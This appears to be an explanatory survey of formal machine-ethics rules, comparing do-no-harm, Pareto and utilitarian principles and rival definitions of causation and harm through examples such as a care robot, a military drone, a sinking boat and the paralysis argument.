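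Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) formalise several rules based on consequences in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) summarises these rules. One forbids *purely detrimental actions*, whose consequences are all bad. Like do-no-harm, this rule depends only on the signs of the utilities, but it is much weaker. It permits Drug, and it would permit throwing the switch on the railway, because each has at least one good consequence. It forbids Wait if the pain counts as a consequence of waiting, but not if only facts that the robot causes count as consequences.

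Their *principle of least bad consequence* forbids an action if its worst consequence is the worst that any available action could have. It requires the consequences to be ranked but not given numerical values. If pain is the worst consequence, the rule forbids Wait and Pillow and permits Drug and Nurse. If nausea is the worst, it forbids only Drug. Taken literally, the rule as summarized by Sarmiento and colleagues forbids every action when all of them have the same worst consequence, for example when the patient will be in pain whatever the robot does and nothing worse can happen. A comparison of worst consequences should permit every action in that case.

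### Ranking good and bad consequences separately

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, rank the good facts among themselves and the bad facts among themselves. In their version of utilitarianism, one decision is better than another if its set of good facts is preferable *and* its set of bad facts is preferable. A decision is acceptable if it is better than all the others, unacceptable if some other decision is better than it, and otherwise undetermined. This avoids weighing a good fact against a bad one, but the designer still needs a way to get from preferences between single facts to preferences between sets. They offer two:

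- *EachForOne*: set F is preferable to set G if each fact in F is preferable to at least one fact in G.
- *OneForEach*: set F is preferable to set G if, for each fact in G, at least one fact in F is preferable to it.

For the care robot, assume that relief is preferable to sleep and that nausea is preferable to pain. The results are surprising.

| Option | EachForOne | OneForEach |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Undetermined | Unacceptable |
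| Drug | Unacceptable | Undetermined |
| Nurse | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Pillow | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Nurse is not better than Wait under either criterion, although Nurse brings relief and Wait brings pain, because Wait has no good facts and Nurse has no bad ones. Under EachForOne, {*relief*} is not preferable to Wait's empty set of good facts, because that set contains nothing for relief to beat. Under OneForEach, Nurse's empty set of bad facts is not preferable to {*pain*}, because it contains nothing that could beat pain. This problem does not arise in the paper's own examples, where every decision has at least one good fact and one bad one.

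A programmer can repair this by adding that having some good facts is better than having none, and that having no bad facts is better than having some. Nurse then beats Wait and Pillow under both criteria. Under EachForOne it also beats Drug, but for a poor reason. Relief is preferable to sleep, so {*relief*} counts as preferable to {*relief*, *sleep*}, even though the second set also includes relief. If the program removed the shared relief before comparing, Drug would have the better set of good facts, Nurse would have the better set of bad facts, and neither would beat the other.

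Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that different criteria can give different results, and that preferences between sets of facts may lack properties that preferences between single facts have. They also let the designer sort facts into *fields* and rank the fields. Any good fact in a higher field is then preferable to any good fact in a lower one, and any bad fact in a lower field is preferable to any bad fact in a higher one.

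They apply this to a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. A missile is already flying towards a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat, or it can continue to the launcher and let the missile strike. Without fields, both decisions are undetermined. If human safety ranks above goods, the drone must block the missile.

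Applying do-no-harm and the Pareto principle together leads to the opposite decision. Do-no-harm forbids blocking the missile because this would destroy the drone, which doing nothing would avoid. Carrying on to the launcher causes no harm, since the missile would hit the shed anyway, and it dominates doing nothing because it protects the factory. The drone must therefore save the factory and leave the civilians exposed to the missile. If the designer gives the loss of the drone a utility of zero, both decisions are permitted, and the ranking of fields can settle the choice in favour of the civilians.

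Bonnemains and colleagues point out that fields also have a weakness, because even a minor fact in a higher field outweighs any fact in a lower one. If human safety ranks above goods, a grazed knee outweighs the loss of the factory.

### Putting good and bad consequences on one scale

Dubois and colleagues make the stronger assumption that good and bad facts share one scale of importance, so that a strong reason for an option can outweigh a weak reason against it. The scale has only levels, such as "strong" and "weak", with a large step from each level to the next. They first require that an option be at least as good as another if it has all of the other's good facts and no bad facts that the other lacks. This is Pareto dominance without requiring a strict improvement.

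One of their examples shows why a common scale is useful. Lucy can spend the summer at home or at her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, where her only problem would be a mildly annoying sister-in-law. Dominance cannot compare the two options. Do-no-harm forbids the trip because of the annoyance, so Lucy must stay home under the two principles together. On a common scale, she goes because the estate is a strong reason to go and the annoyance is only a weak reason to stay home.

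They study several rules for comparing options on such a scale. Suppose pain and relief are strong, and sleep and nausea are weak. The rules then rank the care robot's options as follows, where > means "better than" and = means "tied with".

| How the rule compares two options | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Strongest good facts with each other, strongest bad facts with each other | Nurse > Drug > Pillow > Wait |
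| Strongest reason on either side | Nurse = Drug > Pillow = Wait |
| Strongest reason on either side, after removing shared facts | Nurse = Drug > Pillow > Wait |
| Number of good facts and number of bad facts, level by level | Nurse and Drug incomparable, both > Pillow > Wait |
| Good facts minus bad facts, level by level | Nurse = Drug > Pillow > Wait |

Dubois and colleagues call the rule in the top row a Pareto rule, but unlike HERA's, it compares only the strongest good fact and the strongest bad fact of each option. Relief is the strongest good fact for both Drug and Nurse, so the sleep that Drug adds doesn't count in its favor. Drug's nausea does count against it, because Nurse has no bad facts. Nurse is therefore the better option under this rule, even though sleep and nausea are equally important.

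The rule in the next row counts a reason against one option as a reason for the other, then compares the strongest reasons on each side. Nurse beats Pillow because the strongest reasons, relief and the avoidance of pain, both favour Nurse, while the only reason for Pillow is sleep. But Pillow ties with Wait because the pain they share is a stronger reason than the sleep that only Pillow provides. Dubois and colleagues call this the *drowning effect*. Removing shared facts before comparing the options solves it.

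The last two rules compare the number of good and bad facts at each level, starting at the highest and stopping at the first level where the actions differ. Nurse and Drug each have one strong good fact and no strong bad ones, so the decision depends on the weak facts. Drug has one weak good fact and one weak bad fact, while Nurse has none. If the rule counts good and bad facts separately, Drug is better on good facts but worse on bad ones, so the two actions are incomparable. If one weak good fact can cancel one weak bad fact, they tie.

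Dubois and colleagues prove that the rule in the bottom row, which they call *Lexi*, is the only one that ranks every pair of options consistently, ignores shared facts and never overturns a strict preference based on the strongest reason, without changing how single facts compare. They also show that it amounts to adding up numbers. With four facts in the example, a strong fact can count as 4 and a weak one as 1, so that three weak facts cannot outweigh a strong one. The totals are:

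- **Nurse:** 4
- **Drug:** 4 + 1 − 1 = 4
- **Pillow:** 1 − 4 = −3
- **Wait:** −4

The designer only has to sort the facts into levels, but the result is a utilitarian sum with very uneven weights. An option at the top of the ranking therefore always satisfies the Pareto principle, as any option with the highest sum does. The protection against causing harm also disappears. If a trolley model lists six deaths as separate facts of equal importance, Lexi requires the bystander to throw the switch, because one death is less bad than five.

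The remaining rules that Berreby and colleagues formalise also compare good with bad, and most need finer information than levels. Their *principle of benefits versus costs* forbids an action if its bad consequences are more significant than its good ones. *Act utilitarianism* is the utilitarian principle already described. Suppose that relief has a utility of +3, sleep +2, nausea −1 and pain −3. Drug then totals 4, Nurse 3, Pillow −1 and Wait −3, so act utilitarianism requires the drug. The principle of benefits versus costs permits both Drug and Nurse, because it applies to each action separately. Whether it permits Pillow depends on whether the pain, which the pillow neither causes nor relieves, counts as one of that action's bad consequences.

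*Rule utilitarianism* compares what would happen if everyone followed the rule behind each action. The model of one night doesn't include these wider consequences. If robots everywhere gave the drug to anyone who woke in pain, some patients might come to depend on it, and a modeller would have to estimate how many would and how bad that would be.

### The order in which to apply the rules

A program could apply do-no-harm first and then remove any remaining option that another remaining option dominates, or it could apply the Pareto principle first and then remove any option that causes harm. Both orders leave the same options because, by step 2 of the proof, only a harmless option can dominate a harmless one. For the care robot, both leave Nurse and Pillow. Starting with do-no-harm usually takes fewer comparisons, since the program first compares each action only with doing nothing and then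 compares just the harmless ones in pairs.

Applying the Pareto principle first can also cause an error. It removes Wait, but the program must still store the outcome of waiting, because do-no-harm uses that outcome as the baseline. If the program used Nurse as the baseline instead, it would forbid Pillow for causing pain that the patient already had.

The order matters much more once the robot also weighs consequences. If it weighs all four options first, using the utilities above, it selects Drug. Applying do-no-harm then rules out Drug and leaves no option. If the robot applies do-no-harm first, it weighs only Wait, Nurse and Pillow, and calls the nurse. The robot should therefore weigh consequences last.

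If the weights have the right signs and cover every good and bad fact, the option with the highest total is never dominated, so a Pareto filter before the weighing is unnecessary. This also holds among harmless options, so a robot that applies do-no-harm and then maximises utility always satisfies both principles. The filter is useful with rules that ignore some facts. For example, if only Wait and Pillow are available, the ranking by worst violation ties them, but the Pareto principle correctly requires the pillow.

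Dubois and colleagues describe earlier work on artificial intelligence that also puts prohibitions first: constraints determine which decisions are tolerable, and desires then determine the choice among them. This order is hard to defend in the care example, because all the consequences fall on one patient. A patient who would gladly accept some nausea in return for relief and sleep could reasonably object to a robot that refuses to offer the drug. The test of net harm per person would permit the drug, but it would require weights to decide which actions are permitted as well as to rank them.

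All three options in the moving car cause harm, so applying do-no-harm first as an absolute filter would remove every option. A safer procedure applies the Pareto principle first, then applies do-no-harm only if at least one option would survive, and then ranks the remaining options. In the car, the Pareto principle removes nothing because no option dominates another, and do-no-harm is skipped because no option would survive it. If the bruise from braking is the least serious of the three injuries, ranking the options by their worst violation makes the car brake.

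## What counts as causing harm

The guarantee that some option satisfies both principles depends on the but-for test, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test gives the wrong result when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate the problem with a village that drinks from a river. Its water plant can clean the water only if pollution stays below a threshold. Upstream, one factory makes internet-connected speakers and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's wastewater is normally harmless, but the equipment that treats it has broken down. An automated agent runs each factory. Both start production at the same moment, pollution rises to twice the threshold, and the village loses its water.

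If either the speaker factory or the medicine factory had stayed shut, the other's discharge would still have cut off the village's water, so neither launch is a but-for cause. If each agent's model includes the other's launch as a background fact, do-no-harm permits both to start production, and the village goes without water even though neither agent has broken the rule.

Lawyers call this *duplicative causation*. In a variant, the speaker factory starts first and its waste cuts off the water. The medicine factory starts a few hours later. This is *preemptive causation*, or preemption, because one cause takes effect before the other can. Most people would say the speaker factory cut off the water. But under the but-for test there is again no cause, since the medicine factory would have done the same damage a little later.

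### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Sarmiento and colleagues adopt a remedy from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under his *NESS test* (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition causes an outcome if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it.

When both factories start together, two sets of conditions are each sufficient for the water to fail. One contains only the speaker factory's launch. The other contains the medicine factory's launch and the broken equipment, and it would not be sufficient without the launch. Both launches are therefore causes, and so is the broken equipment. When the speaker factory starts first, only its set is complete when the water fails, so the medicine factory's launch is not a cause.

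In the formal version, an event directly causes a fact if it made the fact true and the fact stayed true until the moment in question. The program then finds what triggered that event and continues backwards. In the village example, it traces the failure of the water plant to the discharge of wastewater, and the discharge to the two launches and the broken equipment.

In another example, a person strapped to electrodes gets a shock if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. One agent closes a switch. Later, a second agent closes another switch just as a third turns on the power. The program counts all three actions as causes of the shock. Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving out the second switch because the first was already closed, but decided that this would confuse causation with responsibility. They follow Wright, who divides a legal case into three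 questions: whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce the liability. Only the second question is purely factual.

Do-no-harm forbids whatever causes something bad, so it has no such later stage at which other considerations could excuse an agent. If it used the NESS test instead of the but-for test, it would forbid both launches, including the one that supplies patients with medicine they need to survive.

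### The boat under the Halpern-Pearl definition

The best-known alternative to the but-for test is the Halpern-Pearl definition. In the modified version that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use, y is a cause of φ if and only if

1. y and φ both hold,
2. there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that φ fails when an intervention makes y false and holds those variables at their actual values, and
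3. y has no superfluous parts.

The third condition matters only when y combines several facts. If the set in condition 2 is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test, so any action that is a but-for cause is also a Halpern-Pearl cause.

Holding other variables fixed solves the preemption case. A model can include one variable for whether the speaker waste cut off the water and another for whether the medicine waste did. The medicine waste did not, because the water was already off. If an intervention holds that fact fixed and keeps the speaker factory shut, the village has water, so the speaker launch is a cause. The definition works less well when the factories start together. Removing one launch changes nothing, whatever else the intervention holds fixed, so only the two launches together are a cause, and each is *part of a cause*. A do-no-harm program would have to forbid parts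 of causes too, or it would still permit both launches.

The boat example is also a case of preemption, because drowning overboard preempts going down with the ship. Its equations are *sinks* := ¬*throw*, *big dies* := *throw* ∨ *sinks* and *three die* := *sinks*. The new verdicts follow from these equations in five steps.

1. When the crew throws the biggest person overboard, *throw* and *big dies* are true and *sinks* is false.
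2. An intervention holds *sinks* at false and also sets *throw* to false. *Big dies* becomes false, so the throw is a cause of the death.
3. The death has a utility of −1, so do-no-harm now forbids throwing. It still permits refraining, because *refrain* appears in no equation and therefore causes nothing under this definition either.
4. Pareto dominance does not depend on causes, so the Pareto principle still forbids refraining.
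5. Do-no-harm forbids one option and the Pareto principle forbids the other, so no option satisfies both.

The earlier proof fails at the step claiming that any option that dominates a harmless one is also harmless. Leaving everyone aboard is harmless under do-no-harm, and throwing dominates it but now causes a death.

The order in which a program applies the principles therefore matters too. If it applies do-no-harm first, refraining is the only option left, so nothing can dominate it and all four people drown. If it applies the Pareto principle first and skips do-no-harm when that would rule out every remaining option, the crew throws one person overboard and three live. Double effect permits the throw under either definition of cause, because the death is not a means to the rescue and the effects still add up to more than zero.

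The conflict does not come up in the 2017 HERA paper because Lindner and colleagues set aside Halpern's richer definitions in a footnote as irrelevant to their purposes.

The NESS test leads to the same conflict without imagining anything impossible. The throw was sufficient for the death, and the boat did not sink, so the throw is the only candidate cause. This test therefore avoids an objection that a defender of the but-for test could raise to step 2, which imagines an overloaded boat that stays afloat although nobody has left it. Sarmiento and colleagues criticise the Halpern-Pearl definition for allowing such impossible situations, quoting Halpern's admission that he is "sort of violating the way the world works".

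The but-for test also has consequences that are harder to accept than its result in the boat case. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The bombing is not a but-for cause of the deaths, so do-no-harm permits it. If the model assigns values only to the refugees' lives, the Pareto principle also permits it, because the same people die either way. A designer who wants do-no-harm to forbid the bombing needs a richer definition of cause, and must then accept the conflict in the boat case or find another way to distinguish the two cases.

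### Causing a bad event and harming a person

Harming someone is different from causing a bad event. A surgeon who removes a tumour causes a wound, but most people would deny that the surgeon harms the patient. The do-no-harm principle in HERA concerns only bad events, since HERA's models contain no people.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the *counterfactual comparative account* as the most widely accepted definition of harming. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. The surgeon does not harm a patient who would otherwise have died. The crew does not harm the biggest person either, even if the throw causes the death, because that person would have drowned anyway. The test of net harm per person, offered earlier as a way to permit surgery, is this account with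 doing nothing as the alternative.

The philosopher Ben Bradley regards preemption as one of two especially serious objections to the account. Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack he would have been no better off, because the cannonball would have killed him, so on this account the heart attack did not harm him. Likewise, the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway, so on this account the bombing did not harm them either, and the account cannot distinguish the bombing from the boat.

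The other objection concerns omissions. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

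The account is also unclear about which alternative an act should be compared with. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed it in both. Batman is better off than he would have been, but the Joker has plainly harmed him. The right comparison seems to be with leaving Batman alone, which the Joker could have done.

Some philosophers avoid the comparison by listing intrinsically bad states. Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. HERA's principle is similar, because the modeller decides beforehand which facts are bad. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, though owning half a jackpot is not a bad state. A HERA modeller could answer by listing the loss itself as a bad fact, but would have to foresee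 every such loss.

### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers and colleagues keep the comparison and add a standard of what the person could expect. Their model collects everything that matters to a person into a single outcome O, gives each possible outcome o a utility u(o), and includes a *default utility* d. An action x harms the person if and only if the actual outcome o satisfies two conditions:

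- **H1:** u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- **H2:** for some alternative action x′ and outcome o′, performing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

"Causes" here means causation under the Halpern-Pearl definition. For *strict harm* they add a third condition:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would really have followed from x′.

Unlike o″, o′ may depend on holding other variables fixed. In the example of Batman's heart attack, his death satisfies H1 if the default is that he is alive. H2 holds because he lives if we remove the heart attack while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. H3 holds because, with nothing held fixed, he would have died even without the heart attack, and so would have been no worse off. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him.

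Whether withholding a tip counts as harm depends on the default. A customer considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The waiter's utility is 1 with the tip and 0 without it. H2 holds because not tipping causes the worse outcome. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, a reasonable default is 1, so H1 also holds and the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0, so H1 fails and there is no harm. The default matters in the same way in the golf clubs example. Robin normally has no claim to the clubs, but he might if he were the caddy of a professional golfer who had bought him a set every season.

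Combining everything into one outcome also solves the problem of surgery. The patient will be either alive with a wound or dead. Operating leads to the better outcome, so H2 fails and the surgeon harms nobody. A version with three outcomes is less clear. Suppose Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river, but could have rescued her without the injury. Whether Veronica harms Betty depends on whether the default is Betty safe and uninjured or Betty drowned. Beckers and colleagues find the drowning default quite defensible, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty.

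The concept of strict harm is meant to distinguish cases where an agent causes harm but prevents something worse. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and has no time to hand control to Bob, its passenger. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him, but less severely than a collision would have. If the utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the collision, and the default is 1, the car harms Bob. But the collision would have been worse, so the harm is not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes the option of alerting him and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harms him.

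### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. When everything is certain, the harm that action a does to a person is

h(a) = max(0, U(ā) − U(a)),

where ā is the default action and U is the person's utility. Taking the maximum with zero means that a benefit does not count as negative harm. (With uncertainty, they take an expected value, which a later section covers.)

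If the default in an American restaurant is to tip, withholding the tip harms the waiter by 1 − 0 = 1. If the default in a European restaurant is not to tip, the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdicts.

They add a *path-specific* version to handle preemption, which ignores some of the action's effects. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs just before Eve would have done so. The total harm is zero because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. To find the *direct harm*, one ignores Alice's effect on Eve and assumes that Eve steals nothing, as in fact happened. Alice does Bob direct harm because, on that assumption, he would have kept his clubs if she had left him alone.

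Richens and colleagues argue that people need measures of both direct harm and total harm, and give two stories that the same equations describe. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many people would say that Alice harms Bob by stealing but not by shooting. Richens and colleagues therefore measure direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

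Each of these definitions can replace the causal test in do-no-harm, which then forbids an action if it harms anyone. The resulting verdicts on the boat are:

| Meaning of harm | Throw the biggest person overboard | Leave everyone aboard | Options that also satisfy the Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause of a bad fact | Permitted | Permitted | Throw |
| Halpern-Pearl cause of a bad fact | Forbidden | Permitted | None |
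| Default utility: everyone alive | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |
| Default utility: everyone drowned | Permitted | Permitted | Throw |
| Default action of refraining, total harm | Permitted | Permitted | Throw |
| Default action of refraining, direct harm | Forbidden | Permitted | None |

If the default utility is based on everyone living, leaving the boat alone harms the three people whom the throw would have saved, so both options are forbidden. If it is based on everyone drowning, neither option harms anyone, because nobody can end up worse off than the default. The more elaborate definitions therefore don't settle the case, since the answer depends on which default or path the modeller chooses.

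### The dispute between the two approaches

Beckers and colleagues object that on Richens and colleagues' account a default action can never be harmful, since comparing it with itself always gives zero. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the account implies that the doctor has not harmed the patient, which seems false. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison and does not have to be the action the doctor ought to take. Asking whether the medicine harmed the patient calls for a comparison with no treatment, which shows that it did.

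Beckers and colleagues also object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing which causal paths to consider. Richens and colleagues reply that medical researchers, too, have to specify a baseline treatment, and sometimes a path, before they can measure a treatment's effect. This is a fair answer for a researcher with a definite question, but it is less helpful for a robot that must decide whether an action is permissible, because somebody has to choose the question for the robot.

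Richens and colleagues argue that Halpern-Pearl causation also classifies some harmless choices as harms. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. If we imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier survives. The officer's inaction therefore counts as a cause of the death and, with survival as the default, as a harm. H3 does not rule this out, because the soldier would in fact have died either way. The objection is strong because the same reasoning gave the right answer about the heart attack.

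Another of their examples concerns the default utility. Alice hacks Bob's credit card and takes some money. Eve feels sorry for him and gives him the same amount, so he ends up where he started. If the default is his starting position, H1 fails, so by the definition Alice did not harm him. A modeller could avoid this result by assessing Bob's position immediately after the theft, but would then need a separate outcome for each point in time.

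Definitions of harm also disagree about a patient with two possible treatments. A mild drug cures some people and has no effect on others. A stronger drug cures everyone except those who are allergic to it, whom it kills. A doctor gives the mild drug to a patient it does not help, and the patient dies of the disease. The stronger drug would have cured them. Richens and colleagues compare the mild drug with no treatment and find no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare all the options at once and find that the mild drug harmed the patient. The 2026 version of that paper still criticises Richens and colleagues for relying on but-for causation, for comparing each treatment separately with no treatment, and for using the result of no treatment as the default. It also drops condition H3 for simplicity, on the grounds that it rarely matters.

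A do-no-harm principle that compares all the options at once can forbid every option, as the Asimovian principle did. If the robot that can reach only one of two drowning swimmers rescues Ann, then Ben dies, and he would have lived if the robot had rescued him instead. With survival as the default, rescuing Ann harms Ben, rescuing Ben harms Ann, and doing nothing harms both. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem if the default action is to do nothing, because neither rescue leaves anyone worse off than doing nothing would.

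### Omissions as causes

According to Beckers and colleagues, a failure to act can cause harm. For example, someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and forgets can cause the plants to die. In HERA, a failure to act cannot cause harm if the modeller treats it as refraining. Lindner and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that it separates causing harm from letting it happen.

This means that neglect can never violate do-no-harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans and recommends surgery when it finds a tumour. It overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. If the system's only other option is to recommend surgery, a HERA modeller would naturally treat making no recommendation as refraining. The system then causes nothing, so its mistake does not violate do-no-harm. The hospital might argue that using the system is the best policy because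 it is more accurate than people overall, and the patient's family might answer that a human would probably have seen the tumour. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, but a model in which refraining causes nothing cannot represent that disagreement.

There are good reasons not to count every omission as a cause of harm. If every failure to act were a cause, then when a plant died of thirst, everyone who could have watered it would have caused its death, including neighbours who never promised to. Richens and colleagues discuss a passing bystander with no duty of care who decides not to treat a patient. They say the bystander fails to benefit the patient but does not harm them, though this failure may still be morally reprehensible. On this view, do-no-harm should ignore omissions and another principle should deal with them.

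The Pareto principle can partly address this. If watering the plants has no bad consequences, watering them dominates leaving them to die. But the principle treats the person who promised to water them the same as everyone else, and it no longer requires anyone to water them if doing so has any bad consequence, such as wet shoes.

A HERA modeller could instead write *plants die* := *refrain* for the person who promised and *plants die* := ¬*water* for a neighbour who did not. Do-no-harm would then forbid only the broken promise. But the physical facts are the same for both people, so the equations would record a duty as well as causal facts. This goes against Wright's demand that questions about causation be purely factual.

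Richens and colleagues give the example of a doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require. The default action is to treat, so withholding the treatment can harm the patient. For a bystander, the default is to do nothing. The default distinguishes the two cases, even though the equations that describe them can be the same.

When harm is measured against a default action instead of doing nothing, some option still satisfies both do-no-harm and the Pareto principle, provided that harm means total harm and both principles compare how well off each person is. Do-no-harm always permits the default action, because harm is measured against it. Any option that dominates a permitted one also leaves nobody worse off than the default, so the earlier proof works with the default action in place of doing nothing. The guarantee fails if only direct harm counts, as the boat example shows.

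Measuring harm against a default action helps in the case of a moving car, where carrying on injures a pedestrian, swerving injures a cyclist and braking bruises a passenger. If braking is the default, do-no-harm permits it and forbids the other two. But the designer has then decided in advance that the passenger should be the one hurt. If a lifeguard robot's default is to rescue the nearer of two swimmers, rescuing the other one counts as harming the nearer swimmer, so do-no-harm forbids a choice that the Pareto principle would allow.

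## Uncertain outcomes and the risk of harm

All these definitions of harm assume that the robot knows the consequences of each action and which facts are bad, but in practice it may know neither. HERA deals with uncertainty about values, but uncertainty about outcomes is harder for both do-no-harm and the Pareto principle.

### When the robot does not know what is good

A *doxastic causal agency model* ("doxastic" means "concerning belief") is a pair (B, π), where B is a set of causal agency models and π gives each one a probability that measures how strongly the robot believes it. The robot's degree of belief that an action is permissible under a principle is the total probability of the models in which that principle permits it.

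In "Cake or Death", the robot can only kill three people or bake them a cake. Lindner and colleagues give it four models:

- M1: both the deaths and the cake are bad.
- M2: only the cake is good.
- M3: only the deaths are good.
- M4: both are good.

Each model starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot then sees someone praise a cake. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, so it multiplies each model's probability by 0.8 if the cake is good in that model and by 0.2 if it is bad, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises M2 and M4 to 0.40 each and lowers M1 and M3 to 0.10 each. Next it sees someone condemn a death, and the same calculation gives M1 to M4 probabilities of 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16. Its beliefs that each action is permissible change as follows.

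| Action and principle | At the start | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, Pareto | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Killing, Pareto | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Baking, do-no-harm | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Killing, do-no-harm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The Pareto figures come from the 2017 paper, and the do-no-harm figures follow from the same models. The Pareto principle permits baking in every model except M3 and killing in every model except M2. Do-no-harm permits baking only in M2 and M4, where the cake is good, and killing only in M3 and M4. In M1 it forbids both, and the robot cannot refrain, so it has no permissible option. After both observations, the robot still gives M1 a probability of 0.16.

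Nearly half of the Pareto figure of 0.36 for killing comes from M1. If the robot could also do nothing, that option would dominate both baking and killing in M1, and their Pareto figures would then equal their do-no-harm figures. Do-no-harm permits doing nothing in all four models, so the robot would be certain that it was permissible, but the Pareto principle permits it only in M1, so the robot's final belief that it was permissible would be 0.16.

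These figures do not determine how sure the robot must be before it acts. A belief of 0.80 may be enough for baking a cake, but nobody would want a robot to kill three people because it was 80% sure that this was permissible.

### Forbidding any chance of harm

The four models differ only in their utilities, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes to future work. But their definition allows models with different equations. A delivery robot about to cross a road could have one model in which crossing injures a cyclist and another in which it does not. Under do-no-harm, the robot's degree of belief that crossing is permissible is then the probability that crossing injures nobody.

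The strictest rule requires this probability to be 1. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) formalises a rule of this kind for breaking the law: an action violates the rule if any outcome with a probability above zero does. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in rejecting such rules as too restrictive. Applied to harm, the rule would forbid every vaccination and bar the delivery robot from every road. It would permit refraining only because, in HERA, refraining never causes anything.

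### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in seven steps that much milder views about harm lead to almost the same result.

1. Nearly every action has a vast number of unforeseeable effects. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That person may later cause a fatal accident that would not otherwise have happened. The drive may equally prevent fatal accidents.
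2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
3. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. Otherwise a driver could run over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are about to drown.
4. There is no matching extra reason to provide a benefit oneself instead of letting it happen. Someone who can save one person with a vial of medicine should let another rescuer save five with it.
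5. The agent has no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms after going out than after staying at home. But the agent *does* the harms that follow from going out, and only *allows* those that follow from staying at home.
6. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent should choose the option that these reasons favour most on average, weighting each outcome by its probability.
7. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.

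It follows that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the usual views about harm.

Do-no-harm reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps because it ignores benefits. If a drive will almost certainly lead to some death that would not have occurred if the driver had stayed at home, it almost certainly causes something bad. A HERA robot may drive only because the modeller leaves these distant effects out of the file.

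The philosopher James Lenman thinks that effects nobody could foresee are morally irrelevant, so he would approve of leaving them out. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this view requires a line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects, and that no single probability can set it. Suppose that pressing a button brings a small benefit but has a chance, just below the limit, of killing one person. Anyone who then learned that the button might kill a million people, with the same probability, ought to reconsider pressing it.

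Other critics deny that the agent *does* these distant harms, for instance because other people's free choices intervene. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms dealer who sells to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will murder civilians and could buy the weapons elsewhere. The sale still seems wrong, but HERA's but-for test misses this because the civilians would die anyway. A critic might also object that the causal chain is too long and obscure. But if someone presses a button on a stage magician's machine with millions of unknown parts, and this kills a member of the audience, the person who pressed it has still done harm.

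It is also unclear whether sitting still avoids doing harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves, staying still looks like killing. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this makes them less sure the argument implies that we should stay still, but they suspect that whatever it implies we should do instead would be only slightly less unpleasant.

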